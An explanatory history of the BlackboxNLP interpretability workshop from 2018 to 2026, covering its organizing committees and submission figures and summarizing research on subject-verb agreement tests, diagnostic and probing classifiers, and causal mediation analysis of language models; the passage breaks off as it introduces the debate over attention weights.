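# The organizers of BlackboxNLP and their research, 2018 to 2026

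## The workshop and its organizers, edition by edition

BlackboxNLP is an annual workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks that process language. Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University and Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University started it in 2018, alongside a large computational linguistics conference in Brussels. Later organizers also held it alongside a large conference, so that attendees could add a day of workshop talks and posters to their trip.

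The founders of BlackboxNLP (2018) said that neural networks had quickly become central to language and speech systems, but that the gains in accuracy had typically come with less understanding of what a network learns and how it computes its answers. They started the workshop to bring together people who were trying to study the inner workings of these networks, drawing on machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. The organizers of BlackboxNLP (2026) named the same four disciplines.

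An organizing committee of three to eight people runs each edition, chooses the invited speakers and edits the proceedings. A much larger program committee reviews the submissions. Under the 2026 *Call for Papers*, an archival paper has up to eight pages, undergoes double-blind review and appears in the proceedings. An extended abstract has two pages, may describe unfinished work or work published elsewhere, and is not included in the proceedings.

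Nearly everyone on these committees uses the same few concepts in their research. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. As it processes a sentence, it computes representations, which are lists of numbers standing for a word, a sentence or a sound. A probing classifier (also called a probe or diagnostic classifier) is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from those representations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain that information in some form, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal intervention, which means changing the network's internal state and measuring how its output changes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior by the internal parts that produce it. The workshop's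 organizers describe it as reverse engineering and added it to their published list of topics in 2023.

In a paper at BlackboxNLP 2018, Shauli Ravfogel, Yoav Goldberg and Francis Tyers had networks predict the grammatical number of Basque verbs, which requires some grasp of sentence structure. The networks did worse than earlier work on English had suggested they would. The researchers used probes to look for the reason. Their tentative finding was that the networks seemed to rely on local cues instead of the sentence's hierarchical structure.

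### Nine editions

The organizers reported different figures in different years. They reported 76 submissions in both 2018 and 2022, counting papers and abstracts together, and also gave submission totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025. For 2019, 2020 and 2021, they reported only the number accepted. In the table, ACL is the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and EMNLP is the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. The 2026 row lists the committee as announced before the workshop.

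| Edition | Host and place | Organizers, with affiliation at the time | Submitted and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | Tal Linzen (Johns Hopkins), Grzegorz Chrupała (Tilburg), Afra Alishahi (Tilburg) | 76 submissions; 8 talks and 47 posters on the program |
| BlackboxNLP 2019 | ACL, Florence | Tal Linzen (Johns Hopkins), Grzegorz Chrupała (Tilburg), Yonatan Belinkov (Harvard and MIT), Dieuwke Hupkes (Amsterdam) | Accepted: 29 archival papers, 16 abstracts |
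| BlackboxNLP 2020 | EMNLP, online | Afra Alishahi (Tilburg), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Grzegorz Chrupała (Tilburg), Dieuwke Hupkes (Amsterdam), Yuval Pinter (Georgia Tech), Hassan Sajjad (Qatar Computing Research Institute) | Accepted: 31 archival papers, 9 abstracts |
| BlackboxNLP 2021 | EMNLP, online and hybrid | Jasmijn Bastings (Google), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Emmanuel Dupoux (École Normale Supérieure and INRIA), Mario Giulianelli (Amsterdam), Dieuwke Hupkes (Facebook AI Research), Yuval Pinter (Ben-Gurion), Hassan Sajjad (Qatar Computing Research Institute) | Accepted: 43 archival papers, 8 abstracts |
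| BlackboxNLP 2022 | EMNLP, Abu Dhabi and online | Jasmijn Bastings (Google), Dieuwke Hupkes (Meta), Yanai Elazar and Sarah Wiegreffe (both Allen Institute for AI), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Naomi Saphra (New York University) | 76 submissions; accepted: 33 archival papers, 13 abstracts |
| BlackboxNLP 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore | Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Sophie Hao (New York University), Jaap Jumelet (Amsterdam), Najoung Kim (Boston University and Google), Arya McCarthy (Johns Hopkins), Hosein Mohebbi (Tilburg) | 66 submissions; accepted: 29 full papers, 17 abstracts |
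| BlackboxNLP 2024 | EMNLP, Miami | Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Najoung Kim (Boston University), Jaap Jumelet (Amsterdam), Hosein Mohebbi (Tilburg), Aaron Mueller (Northeastern and Technion), Hanjie Chen (Rice) | 91 submissions; accepted: 35 full papers, 18 abstracts |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou | Dana Arad (Technion), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Hanjie Chen (Rice), Najoung Kim (Boston University), Aaron Mueller (Boston University), Hosein Mohebbi (Tilburg), Gabriele Sarti (Groningen) | 99 submissions; accepted: 28 full papers, 26 abstracts, 3 shared-task papers |
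| BlackboxNLP 2026 | EMNLP, Budapest | Gabriele Sarti (Northeastern), Hosein Mohebbi (Whispp and Amsterdam), Martin Tutek (Zagreb), Dana Arad (Technion), Nils Feldhus (TU Berlin and BIFOLD), Hanjie Chen (Rice), Aaron Mueller (Boston University), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion) | The call for papers predates any count |

The first edition received 76 submissions, more than the founders had expected, and they thanked their reviewers for handling the extra work. The total dropped to 66 in 2023 and then rose to 99 in 2025, about 30 percent more than in the first year. The number of full papers hardly grew. It was 29 in 2019, 43 in 2021 (two of them through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several conferences share) and 28 in 2025, or 31 with the papers from that year's shared task, a common problem on which several teams competed. Abstracts made up most of the rest, and the 26 in 2025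 were the most for any edition since 2019.

The committees also became somewhat more selective, accepting 70 percent of submissions in 2023 (46 of 66) and 58 percent in both 2024 and 2025. These rates combine full papers and abstracts, so the acceptance rate for full papers can't be calculated without knowing how many of the rejected submissions were full papers. The rates also exclude papers from Findings, the main conference's companion publication, which could also be presented at the workshop. There were 28 of these at the workshop in 2022 and 19 in 2023.

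### Turnover and recruitment

Twenty-four people have served on the nine committees, including the one announced for 2026. Belinkov has served on all eight from 2019 to 2026. Nobody else has served on more than four. Hupkes served on four, from 2019 to 2022, and so did Mohebbi, from 2023 to 2026. Seven people left after a single edition.

The founders stepped down in stages. Linzen last organized the workshop in 2019 and was on the program committee by 2020. Alishahi reviewed for the 2019 edition instead of organizing it, then returned as an organizer in 2020. Chrupała and Alishahi, the last founders still organizing, stopped after 2020. Pinter and Sajjad, who had joined in 2020, stayed on for 2021 with Belinkov and Hupkes.

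The committee changed much more abruptly in 2023, when five of the six 2022 organizers left, including Hupkes, and only Belinkov stayed. Since then, at most two organizers have left each year. Mueller and Chen replaced Hao and McCarthy in 2024. Jumelet left after that edition, and Arad and Sarti joined. Tutek and Feldhus joined the 2026 committee, and Kim, who had served three times, is no longer on it.

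At least 18 of the 21 organizers who were not founders had published or reviewed at the workshop before they joined its committee. Eight of them had done so at the first edition, in 2018. Belinkov, then at MIT, was a reviewer. Hupkes had three papers in the program, including one with Giulianelli, who became an organizer in 2021, and another with Jumelet, who became one in 2023. Bastings and four colleagues examined SCAN, a dataset of simple commands and matching action sequences that was meant to test whether networks learn general rules. They reversed the task, so that a model had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that scored well on the original did not necessarily do well on the reversed version. Saphra presented an abstract with Adam Lopez on what language models learn first. Hao, who joined the committee in 2023, was the first author of a paper on networks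 with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Tutek, who became an organizer in 2026, presented a text classifier designed to be interpretable, with Jan Šnajder.

Chen, Elazar, Jumelet and Wiegreffe reviewed for the 2021 edition, and all four had joined an organizing committee by 2024. For the same edition, Mohebbi co-wrote a study that used probes to compare which layers hold linguistic knowledge in several related models, and Feldhus co-wrote a paper on producing explanations efficiently.

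Reviewing looks like the more dependable of the two routes onto the committee. Feldhus reviewed for four editions in a row before joining, Chen for three and Sarti for two. Organizers have thanked their reviewers in nearly every edition, often for good work on short notice, so they presumably knew which reviewers to invite. Some organizers also reviewed after leaving the committee. Hupkes, Saphra and Wiegreffe went back to reviewing in 2023, right after their last year as organizers, and Pinter reviewed for three editions after leaving. Saphra and Wiegreffe also returned as authors in 2024, with a paper on the word "mechanistic".

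Kim, Mueller and Arad are the three organizers without a clear history as authors or reviewers. In 2024, Mueller held positions at both Northeastern and the Technion, Belinkov's university, where Arad was a doctoral candidate in 2025.

That raises the question of how far earlier organizers brought in their own students. Proceedings record affiliations and joint papers, and neither settles who supervised whom. The suggestive cases are these:

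- Mohebbi came from Tilburg, the university of Chrupała and Alishahi, and published a paper with Alishahi at the 2024 edition.
- Arad and Belinkov, with five colleagues, wrote one of the entries to the 2025 shared task.
- Hao and Linzen were the two authors of a Findings paper on verb conjugation, which was on the 2023 program while Hao was an organizer.
- Sarti was a co-author with Chrupała on an abstract about machine translation in the same year, two editions before becoming an organizer.

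A shared university and a joint paper, as with Mohebbi and Arad, are consistent with either a student and an adviser or two colleagues. The evidence is weaker for Hao and Sarti, since a single joint paper can come out of almost any kind of collaboration. The record supports only the more limited claim that many organizers had written papers together before or while they served.

### Employers and career stages

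In the first three editions every organizer worked at a university or a public research institute. In 2021 Bastings joined from Google, and Hupkes moved from the University of Amsterdam to Facebook AI Research. In 2022 two of the six organizers worked for technology companies and two for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, which left only Belinkov and Saphra at universities. In 2023 the only company affiliation was Kim's second one, at Google, and in 2024 and 2025 there was none. The committees are too small for these changes to show a trend, since Hupkes's change of employer alone accounts for half of the company seats in both 2021 and 2022.

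Companies helped fund the workshop from the beginning. Amazon sponsored the first edition together with the cognitive science department at Johns Hopkins, which was the department of one of the founders. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the second. In 2022, Google paid for some participants to attend, and two of the three invited speakers came from companies. Google and Apple sponsored the next two editions, including the 2024 one, whose organizers all came from universities.

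Career stages are harder to follow, because the proceedings list affiliations but not ranks. Several people changed jobs around the time they served. Pinter moved from Georgia Tech to Ben-Gurion University between the two editions. Elazar was at Bar-Ilan University and Wiegreffe at Georgia Tech when they reviewed for the workshop in 2021, and both were at the Allen Institute when they helped organize it a year later. Chen reviewed while at the University of Virginia and was at Rice when joining the organizing committee. Such moves are common early in a research career, but they alone don't establish anyone's rank.

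The organizers' positions are public for the last two editions. The committee on the website of BlackboxNLP (2025) consisted of one senior lecturer (Belinkov), three assistant professors (Mueller, Kim and Chen) and three doctoral candidates (Mohebbi, Sarti and Arad). The 2026 committee has the same senior lecturer, two assistant professors, four postdoctoral researchers and one doctoral candidate. Part of the shift comes from organizers advancing in their careers. Sarti went from doctoral candidate at Groningen to a postdoctoral position at Northeastern. An earlier version of the 2026 website listed Mohebbi as a doctoral candidate at Tilburg, but by the call for papers Mohebbi was combining a postdoctoral position in Amsterdam with a research job at the company Whispp. The other two postdoctoral researchers, Tutek and Feldhus, are the newcomers. The 2026 committee also introduced a track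 for attempts to reproduce earlier results.

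## The founders and Dieuwke Hupkes: testing what networks know about language

Before they started the workshop, Linzen, Alishahi and Chrupała were running experiments on what neural networks learn about language. Linzen studied grammar in written sentences, while Alishahi and Chrupała worked together on speech. Hupkes, who became an organizer in 2019, had helped develop a kind of probe that many researchers at the first edition used.

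### Linzen and the agreement test

In English, a present-tense verb has to match its subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "keys", but the noun closest to the verb is the singular "cabinet". Someone who matched the verb to the closest noun would write "is". Choosing "are" takes some grasp of the sentence's structure, because it requires knowing that "cabinet" belongs to a phrase describing the keys.

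In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned this into a test of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a memory, but it has no built-in grammar. The researchers gave an LSTM the words before the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and trained it to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They drew about 1.35 million of these problems from Wikipedia and kept 90 percent for testing, to include enough examples of rare constructions.

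The LSTM was wrong only 0.83 percent of the time, but most of the sentences were easy. Even a network that received only the nouns was wrong just 5 percent of the time or so. The harder sentences contain an agreement attractor, which is a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does. The table gives the LSTM's error rates with and without an attractor.

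| Last noun between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Opposite number (an attractor) | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The sentence about the keys belongs in the bottom right cell. Matching the verb to the closest noun would give the wrong answer for every sentence in the bottom row, so the LSTM had clearly learned something better. It still made errors on 17.6 percent of the sentences with four attractors. It also seemed to depend on small grammatical words. It was wrong 9.9 percent of the time when a clause such as "that this article lists here" separated the subject from the verb, and 25 percent of the time when the clause had no "that".

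These results come from a network trained specifically to predict the verb's number. A language model gets no such training, so the researchers tested one by comparing the probabilities it gave to "are" and "is" after the same words, a method later researchers adopted. The language model made about eight times as many errors overall as the first network (6.78 percent) and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google was wrong on 28.5 percent of the sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6 percent for the small one. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement.

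Linzen helped overturn that conclusion two years later. He, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTM language models that did well on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020). The models did well even on nonsense sentences, where the meaning of the words is no help. But in another 2018 study, Rebecca Marvin and Linzen wrote their own test sentences, and LSTMs did poorly on some rarer constructions, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims". An LSTM could therefore do well on most of the sentences people write without learning a rule that covers all of them.

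Linzen then studied whether a network would learn the same grammar if trained again. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new sentences of the same kind as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent accuracy.

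They were much less alike on HANS, a set of sentence pairs meant to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One type of pair swaps the subject and the object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the two sentences contain the same words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across the 100 runs. The average was 19 percent, well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so most networks had evidently learned the shortcut. On another type, with phrases such as "the judge behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

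A researcher who had trained BERT only once could have reached almost any conclusion about its grasp of syntax. McCoy and colleagues therefore recommended testing several runs of each network. They suspected that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a network learns. Later evidence supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the 100 networks fall into two groups, one that used syntax and one that mostly compared words, in separate regions of the space of possible solutions.

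Linzen, who moved to New York University, has more recently also used language models to study how people process language. In a 2026 article, Leong and Linzen altered the training data of language models to study how the models learn restrictions on the English passive. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) cites that article. Timkey, Linzen and five colleagues used readers' eye movements to show that predicting the next words and working out a sentence's structure are separable processes. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) cites their study in its discussion of human reading. Linzen has also worked with Ravfogel, the first author of the Basque study at the first workshop, on how language models come to encode whether a statement is true. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026)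 cites the resulting paper.

### Alishahi, Chrupała and networks that learn from speech

Most speech recognition systems of the 2010s learned from large collections of transcribed recordings. Children learn without transcripts, but they often hear speech while looking at what it describes. Alishahi and Chrupała studied networks that learn in a roughly similar way, by matching spoken descriptions to images.

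A network of this kind has two parts. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a spoken description into a list of the same length. Training moves the two lists closer together if the description fits the image and further apart if it does not. For an image $i$, its description $u$ and a description $u'$ of some other image, the penalty during training is

$$\max[0,\ \alpha + d(u,i) - d(u',i)]$$

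where $d$ is the distance between two lists and $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. The penalty falls to zero once the right description is closer to the image than the wrong one by at least $\alpha$. A matching term does the same for wrong images. Nobody tells the network what a word or a speech sound is, so whatever it learns about them has to come from the matching.

*Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) examines which layers of such a network encode phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, like the first sounds of "be" and "me". The sound passes through a convolutional layer, which shortens the signal, then through five recurrent layers, which process it in order. An attention layer then combines the output into one representation of the whole description.

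The researchers recorded each layer's activity during each phoneme and trained a simple classifier to identify the phoneme from it. The classifier was most accurate with the first and second recurrent layers. Its accuracy declined in later layers, although the fifth still held a good deal of information about phonemes.

They also ran a test that needs no classifier. The network processes three syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my". "My" starts with the same consonant as "me" and shares no sounds with "be", so its representation should be closer to that of "me". Over 34,288 sets of three syllables, this held 72 percent of the time for the sound features that go into the network. The figure rose to 84 percent at the second recurrent layer, then fell to 75 percent at the fifth and 67 percent for the final representation, which is lower than for the input features.

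The decline makes sense because matching a description to a picture depends on its meaning, so the exact sounds matter less toward the end of the network. To check this, Alishahi and colleagues took 25 pairs of synonyms, made versions of the same descriptions with each word, and trained classifiers to tell which synonym a description contained. The classifiers could do this easily from any recurrent layer but much less easily from the final representation, so the attention layer seems to remove much of the information about sound while keeping the meaning.

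The researchers warned that any single analysis can mislead, because its result depends on choices such as the type of classifier. The agreement between their tests makes the main finding more convincing. But they used only computer-generated speech, which is cleaner and easier to process than human speech, so real speakers might have produced different results.

Reliability was also the subject of *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), by Alishahi, Chrupała and colleagues. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to a network's output. The parts are usually words in text, but researchers working with speech have to decide how to divide up the signal, and the study examined how much that decision matters. The team tested four methods on networks trained for three speech tasks, repeating the training with different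 random starting points. Networks trained on the same data agreed on the vast majority of answers, but their attributions for the same recording generally agreed poorly. Agreement between attributions was acceptable for only a few specific combinations of settings.

The team took this as evidence that standard attribution methods don't work well enough for speech. That seems right if the goal is an explanation that holds from one training run to the next. But the 100 copies of BERT show that networks with the same scores can work differently, so some of the disagreement could come from the networks rather than the methods.

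*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) credits Hupkes and Chrupała for earlier work that used classifiers to decode information from a network's layers. It uses related measures to follow nine levels of linguistic structure, including phonemes, syllables and words, in networks that learn from audio alone.

### Hupkes and diagnostic classifiers

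Hupkes did a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation before joining Meta, according to Hupkes's *About me*. With Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema in Amsterdam, Hupkes introduced diagnostic classifiers to study how networks process nested arithmetic problems written in words. Hupkes and Zuidema then joined Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues in applying the classifiers to subject-verb agreement in *Under the Hood* (2018). The founders gave the study the best paper award at the first workshop.

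The group used the English language model of Gulordava and colleagues, an LSTM with two layers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 sentences with five words between the subject and the verb, and recorded its internal state after every word.
2. They labeled every recorded state "singular" or "plural", according to the main verb of the sentence.
3. They trained classifiers to predict the label from the state. There were ten of these, one for each of five components in each layer.
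4. They tested the classifiers on new sentences, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The second layer held the clearest information. A classifier could predict the number from this layer's memory cell, the part of an LSTM that carries information from one word to the next. The classifier was correct 91 percent of the time in sentences where the language model chose the right verb, and 65 percent of the time where the model chose the wrong one.

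The group then trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the other positions. A classifier trained on states at the subject did poorly later in the sentence, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well at most positions in that span. The model apparently stored the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. In sentences the model got wrong, the information was already less clear at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, and after the attractor the classifiers did worse than chance.

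This suggested intervening just after the model had read the subject, so the researchers paused it there and had a classifier predict the number from the model's state. They calculated which small change to the state would bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, made that change, and let the model read the rest of the sentence as usual. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions of them.

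The test set had only 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains were three more correct answers on the ordinary sentences and 18 more on the 369 nonsense ones. The researchers also had to supply the right answer for the classifier's correction, so the method could not improve a model in normal use. It is useful as a causal intervention because changing the information about grammatical number also changed the model's choice of verb.

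At the same workshop, Jumelet and Hupkes presented a study of how language models handle words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation. Hupkes then turned increasingly to generalization, meaning how well a network copes with material that differs from its training data. One long dispute in this area is whether neural networks are compositional, that is, whether they work out the meaning of a phrase from its parts and the way the parts fit together. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argued that researchers disagreed partly because they meant different things by the word. They separated five questions and wrote a test for each:

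- Can a network combine familiar words and rules in new ways?
- Can it handle sequences longer than any in its training data?
- Does it work out the meaning of a small part on its own, or does the rest of the expression affect the result?
- Does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- When the training data contains exceptions to a rule, does it favor the rule or the exceptions?

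They applied the tests to three types of network, using an artificial language in which every expression follows strict rules. Separate tests can show that a network is compositional in one sense but not in another, a difference that a single overall score would hide. The tests examine only a network's output, so they can't establish how it arrived at an answer. Linzen and Kim, a later organizer, worked on the same problem in a test called COGS.

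To organize research on generalization, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Their co-authors included Saphra and Elazar, who served with Hupkes on that year's BlackboxNLP organizing committee. The classification records why researchers ran a test, what kind of generalization they were testing, how the test data differed from the training data, where that difference came from, and at which stage of training or testing it arose. HANS, for example, uses artificial sentences to test networks trained on natural ones. The team also designed a one-page card for researchers to describe their own experiments, because they thought the lack of a common description made results hard to compare.

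*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests whether language models know about the places where people speak each language. Many multilingual tests are translated from English, so their questions tend to be about things that matter to English speakers. For each of 31 languages, Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers write 500 questions about topics of local interest, taken from heavily visited Wikipedia pages. They also had the English questions translated into the other languages, and all the other questions translated into English.

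The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 34.4 percent of the questions correctly on average, and its scores in its best and worst languages differed by almost 35 points. Eight of the models did better when asked in the local language than in English. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 24 points, so a model could apparently retrieve a fact in one language but not in another. All of these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

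The comparison of test designs will probably remain useful longer. For some languages, a model's score changed by up to 22 points when Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced the local questions with ones translated from English. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so translated questions may be good enough for choosing between models but not for deciding which languages need more work.

### What the founders wanted from the field

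More than 600 attendees of the main conference signed up for the first BlackboxNLP workshop. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, the workshop's founders, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), described the research presented there and identified four main themes.

One theme was changing a network's input and measuring the effect. For example, Søgaard and colleagues removed punctuation from sentences and found that performance fell more for neural parsers (programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure) than for older ones. Another theme was decoding information from a network's representations, and the founders singled out the study by Giulianelli and colleagues as an example of this work.

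Other researchers designed networks that would be easier to understand. Tutek and Šnajder's text classifier built up its representation of a sentence in steps, so that a person could follow how a word such as "not" changed the result. The remaining theme was training networks on simplified or artificial languages. Two groups trained networks to match opening and closing brackets, and both found that the networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in training. Hao and colleagues added a stack, a component inspired by linguistics, and found that the network made little use of it when the rest of the network was an LSTM.

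The founders were most concerned about evaluation. Researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a method of analysis worked, and many checked only whether its results looked plausible. Some asked people to rate explanations, but the founders pointed out that an explanation can seem like a good reason to a person without being the cause of the network's decision. They asked for more rigorous measurements, which they thought the field needed to make progress and gain acceptance in mainstream language research.

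The founders also wanted shared tasks and common benchmarks, and noted that researchers were already using the agreement datasets of Linzen, Gulordava and their colleagues as benchmarks. They invited more neuroscientists to take part, hoping that they and NLP researchers could together study language in people and machines. Leila Wehbe had given a talk at the first edition on using neural networks to model how the brain represents language.

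## Yonatan Belinkov and the committees of 2020 to 2022: doubts about probes and explanations

Belinkov's early research relied on probes. In 2017, Belinkov, Sajjad and three colleagues used them to study what translation networks learn about word forms, and Belinkov's 2018 MIT dissertation analyzed the representations inside translation and speech recognition networks. Around 2019, when Belinkov joined the organizing committee, researchers were objecting that a probe may learn a property from its own training examples instead of finding it in the representations, and that the network may never use what the probe finds.

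### High scores from untrained networks

A study from the first workshop illustrates the first objection. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on different tasks, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech. They also probed an untrained LSTM. Its weights were random, so it could not have learned anything about English. The table gives the accuracy of the probes and of a baseline that assigns each word its most common part of speech.

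| Labeled sentences used to train the probe | Untrained LSTM (first layer) | Best trained language model | Most common part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10 percent | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 percent | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

When probes were trained on all the labeled sentences, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. Zhang and Bowman suspected that its representations contained some information about the neighboring words, and that a probe with enough examples could memorize which combinations of words go with which part of speech. To check this, they trained other probes to identify the neighboring words, and these did better with the untrained network than with any of the trained ones.

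When the probe was trained on only 1 percent of the sentences, it had too little to memorize, and the untrained network fell far behind. The trained networks had therefore learned something about parts of speech. But a researcher who saw only the 97 percent score could not have known how much of it came from the network.

### Belinkov's review of probing

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, brought these objections together and reviewed the proposed remedies. One is to compare every result with a baseline, such as an untrained network. Another, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is a control task, in which researchers replace the correct labels with random ones. A probe can get these right only by memorizing them, so the difference between the two scores gives a better idea of what the representations contribute:

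$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that complex probes could be very accurate but have low selectivity, while simple linear probes tended to have high selectivity. Control tasks suit properties of single words, such as part of speech, but it is less clear how to design one for a property of a whole sentence.

Researchers also disagreed about how complex a probe should be. A simple probe has less capacity to memorize, but Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Lena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring both a probe's accuracy and the complexity needed to achieve it. Others avoided training a probe. Chrupała and Alishahi, for example, compared the similarities between a network's representations of sentences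 with the similarities between the sentences' grammatical structures.

None of this answers the second objection. In a study with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, Belinkov trained networks on examples that all had the same value for some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still predict the property from the networks' representations. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the property it predicts.

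Belinkov concluded that probes can support relative claims, for instance that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to justify. At the time, researchers had hardly studied how the choice of dataset affects the results. They could only probe for properties they had thought of in advance, and usually only for those with labeled data, which was often in English. Probing had also rarely led to a better network.

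Belinkov recommended causal intervention to find out whether a network uses a property. Giulianelli, who became an organizer in 2021, had led an early study of this kind, which corrected a language model's information about grammatical number. Yanai Elazar, an organizer in 2022, worked with Ravfogel and colleagues on *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which instead removed a property from a model's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe to find the property, erased the information the probe relied on, and repeated the two steps with new probes.

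They found that a property could be easy to probe for without being important to the model's predictions. Belinkov contrasted this with the study of grammatical number, which had found that a probe can identify information the model does use. Researchers therefore have to test each property separately, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

### Causal mediation analysis

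Belinkov was also one of three joint first authors of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which did not use probes. The study adapted a method for separating the ways a treatment can work. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease. Aspirin is the mediator in this example. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the input, and the mediator is some part of the network.

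The team studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Given the words "The nurse said that", the model considered "she" much more likely than "he" as the next word. The researchers measured the bias as a ratio:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

In their example, the probabilities were 3.1 percent for "he" and 22.4 percent for "she", so the ratio was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", it rose to about 13.1. They defined three effects of this replacement, each as a proportional change from the original ratio:

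- The total effect is the change in the ratio when the word changes and the whole network responds to it.
- The direct effect is the change when the word becomes "man" but the chosen part of the network stays as it was for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the word remains "nurse" but the chosen part takes on the state it would have for "man".

The table works through the example for an imaginary group of neurons, the network's smallest units. The first two ratios come from the study, and the last two are invented for illustration.

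| Word in the sentence | State of the chosen neurons | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | as for "nurse" | 0.14 | none (starting point) |
| man | as for "man" | 13.1 | total: 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6 |
| man | as for "nurse" | 12.6 (invented) | direct: 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89 |
| nurse | as for "man" | 0.70 (invented) | indirect: 0.70 / 0.14 − 1 = 4 |

The indirect effect addresses the objection to probes because it is nonzero only if the chosen neurons influence the model's output. In this invented example they have some influence, but most of the effect passes through other parts of the network.

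The main result was that a small part of the network accounted for much of the bias. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose layers each have several attention heads, which pass information from one word to another. The team studied these heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", whose continuation depends on whom "she" refers to. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six of the 10 were in two neighboring middle layers. For the sentences about professions, changing 4 percent of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron.

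The heads acted mostly independently of one another, but the neurons did not. When the researchers changed each neuron by itself, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

The results held in two other models that predict the next word, but less consistently in BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words. The sentences about professions mostly compared "he" with "she". The team also tested singular "they", and its effects were spread much more evenly across the layers. The team took this as a sign that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral references.

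Sajjad, an organizer in 2020 and 2021, had also studied individual neurons with Belinkov, including in a 2019 study on identifying and controlling important neurons in translation networks. A basic difficulty with such work is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), an essay on the history of the field.

### Are attention weights explanations?

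Three organizers of these years took part in a dispute about a different kind of evidence, attention weights. The dispute mostly concerned LSTMs that classify texts, for example movie reviews as positive or negative. In these networks, an attention component assigns a weight to each word's representation. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its answer on the weighted sum of the representations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the answer.

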